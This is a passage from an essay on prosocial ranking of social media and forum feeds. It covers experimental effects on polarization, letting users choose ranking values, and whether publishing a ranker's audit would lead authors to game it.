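- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted scores for qualities such as insults and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
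- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings.

Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of that index, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, fell by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and since Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, a result at the 5% significance level calls for some caution. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between groups or support for partisan violence.

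The rankers that only reordered items are the closest comparison to adding a prosocial term. Rewarding constructive qualities alone had no statistically significant effect on polarization, but rewarding them and pushing down toxic posts reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between these two rankers was not significant, so it isn't clear that the toxicity term was necessary. Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on its own, which is discouraging for ranking by approval across groups, although it used a language model's predictions instead of votes.

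The alternative rankers reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased time on X by 0.32. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. A designer therefore can't assume that a prosocial ranker will make people use a platform less, or that they will enjoy it more.

### Letting users choose

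Some researchers would let each reader decide what the ranking should reward. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) present *Alexandria*, a browser extension that lets X users choose from 78 values and rerank their feeds accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) includes a preregistered experiment on whether people can tell a feed reranked by one basic value from their usual X feed. That is a sensible first test, because a setting is of little use if people can't see what it does. But recognising a value in a feed doesn't mean the feed is better for the reader.

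Letting users choose avoids imposing one view of politeness on everyone. In a forum, though, many readers will presumably never change the settings, so the designer still has to choose a default. People who enjoy hostile arguments could also ask for more of them, and the targets would have no say.

### Does publishing an audit help authors or invite gaming?

A designer who finds a penalty also has to decide whether to tell commenters about it. Commenters probably respond to what a ranking rewards. Stray and colleagues cite theory and observations of creators changing their behaviour to suit an algorithm, and they expect some creators would write more constructively if widely used rankers favoured it. They couldn't test this because their experiment changed only what participants saw.

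Whether publishing an audit improves writing depends on what authors have to do to raise their scores. If the audit shows that clear comments rank higher, authors may write more clearly, which helps readers whatever the motive. If it shows that politeness lowers the score, some may delete polite phrases. If the designer adds a term that rewards prosocial language, an author could instead add an empty "thanks" to every comment.

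A chart of SHAP values could also mislead authors, since a negative value doesn't always mean that raising the feature lowers the score. Results from paired rewrites would be more useful to them. For example, a designer could report that removing an insult raised the score by 0.05 on average, while adding a compliment didn't change it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Frequent posters can discover much of the rule by trial and error, which leaves newcomers at a disadvantage, and members can't object to a penalty they don't know about. One moderator in the Positive Queue study liked fixed thresholds for choosing the best posts because they would show that the moderators weren't manipulating the result. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the ranker's aims, the direction of its main effects and any weight on prosociality, but give the exact cut-offs only to independent auditors.

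A forum with many communities could test the effect of publishing the audit by showing it to a random half of them. People who don't know which communities saw it would then rate new comments from both halves for helpfulness and courtesy. If the ranker's scores rose in the communities that saw the audit but the human ratings didn't, authors there would have learned to raise their scores without writing better comments.
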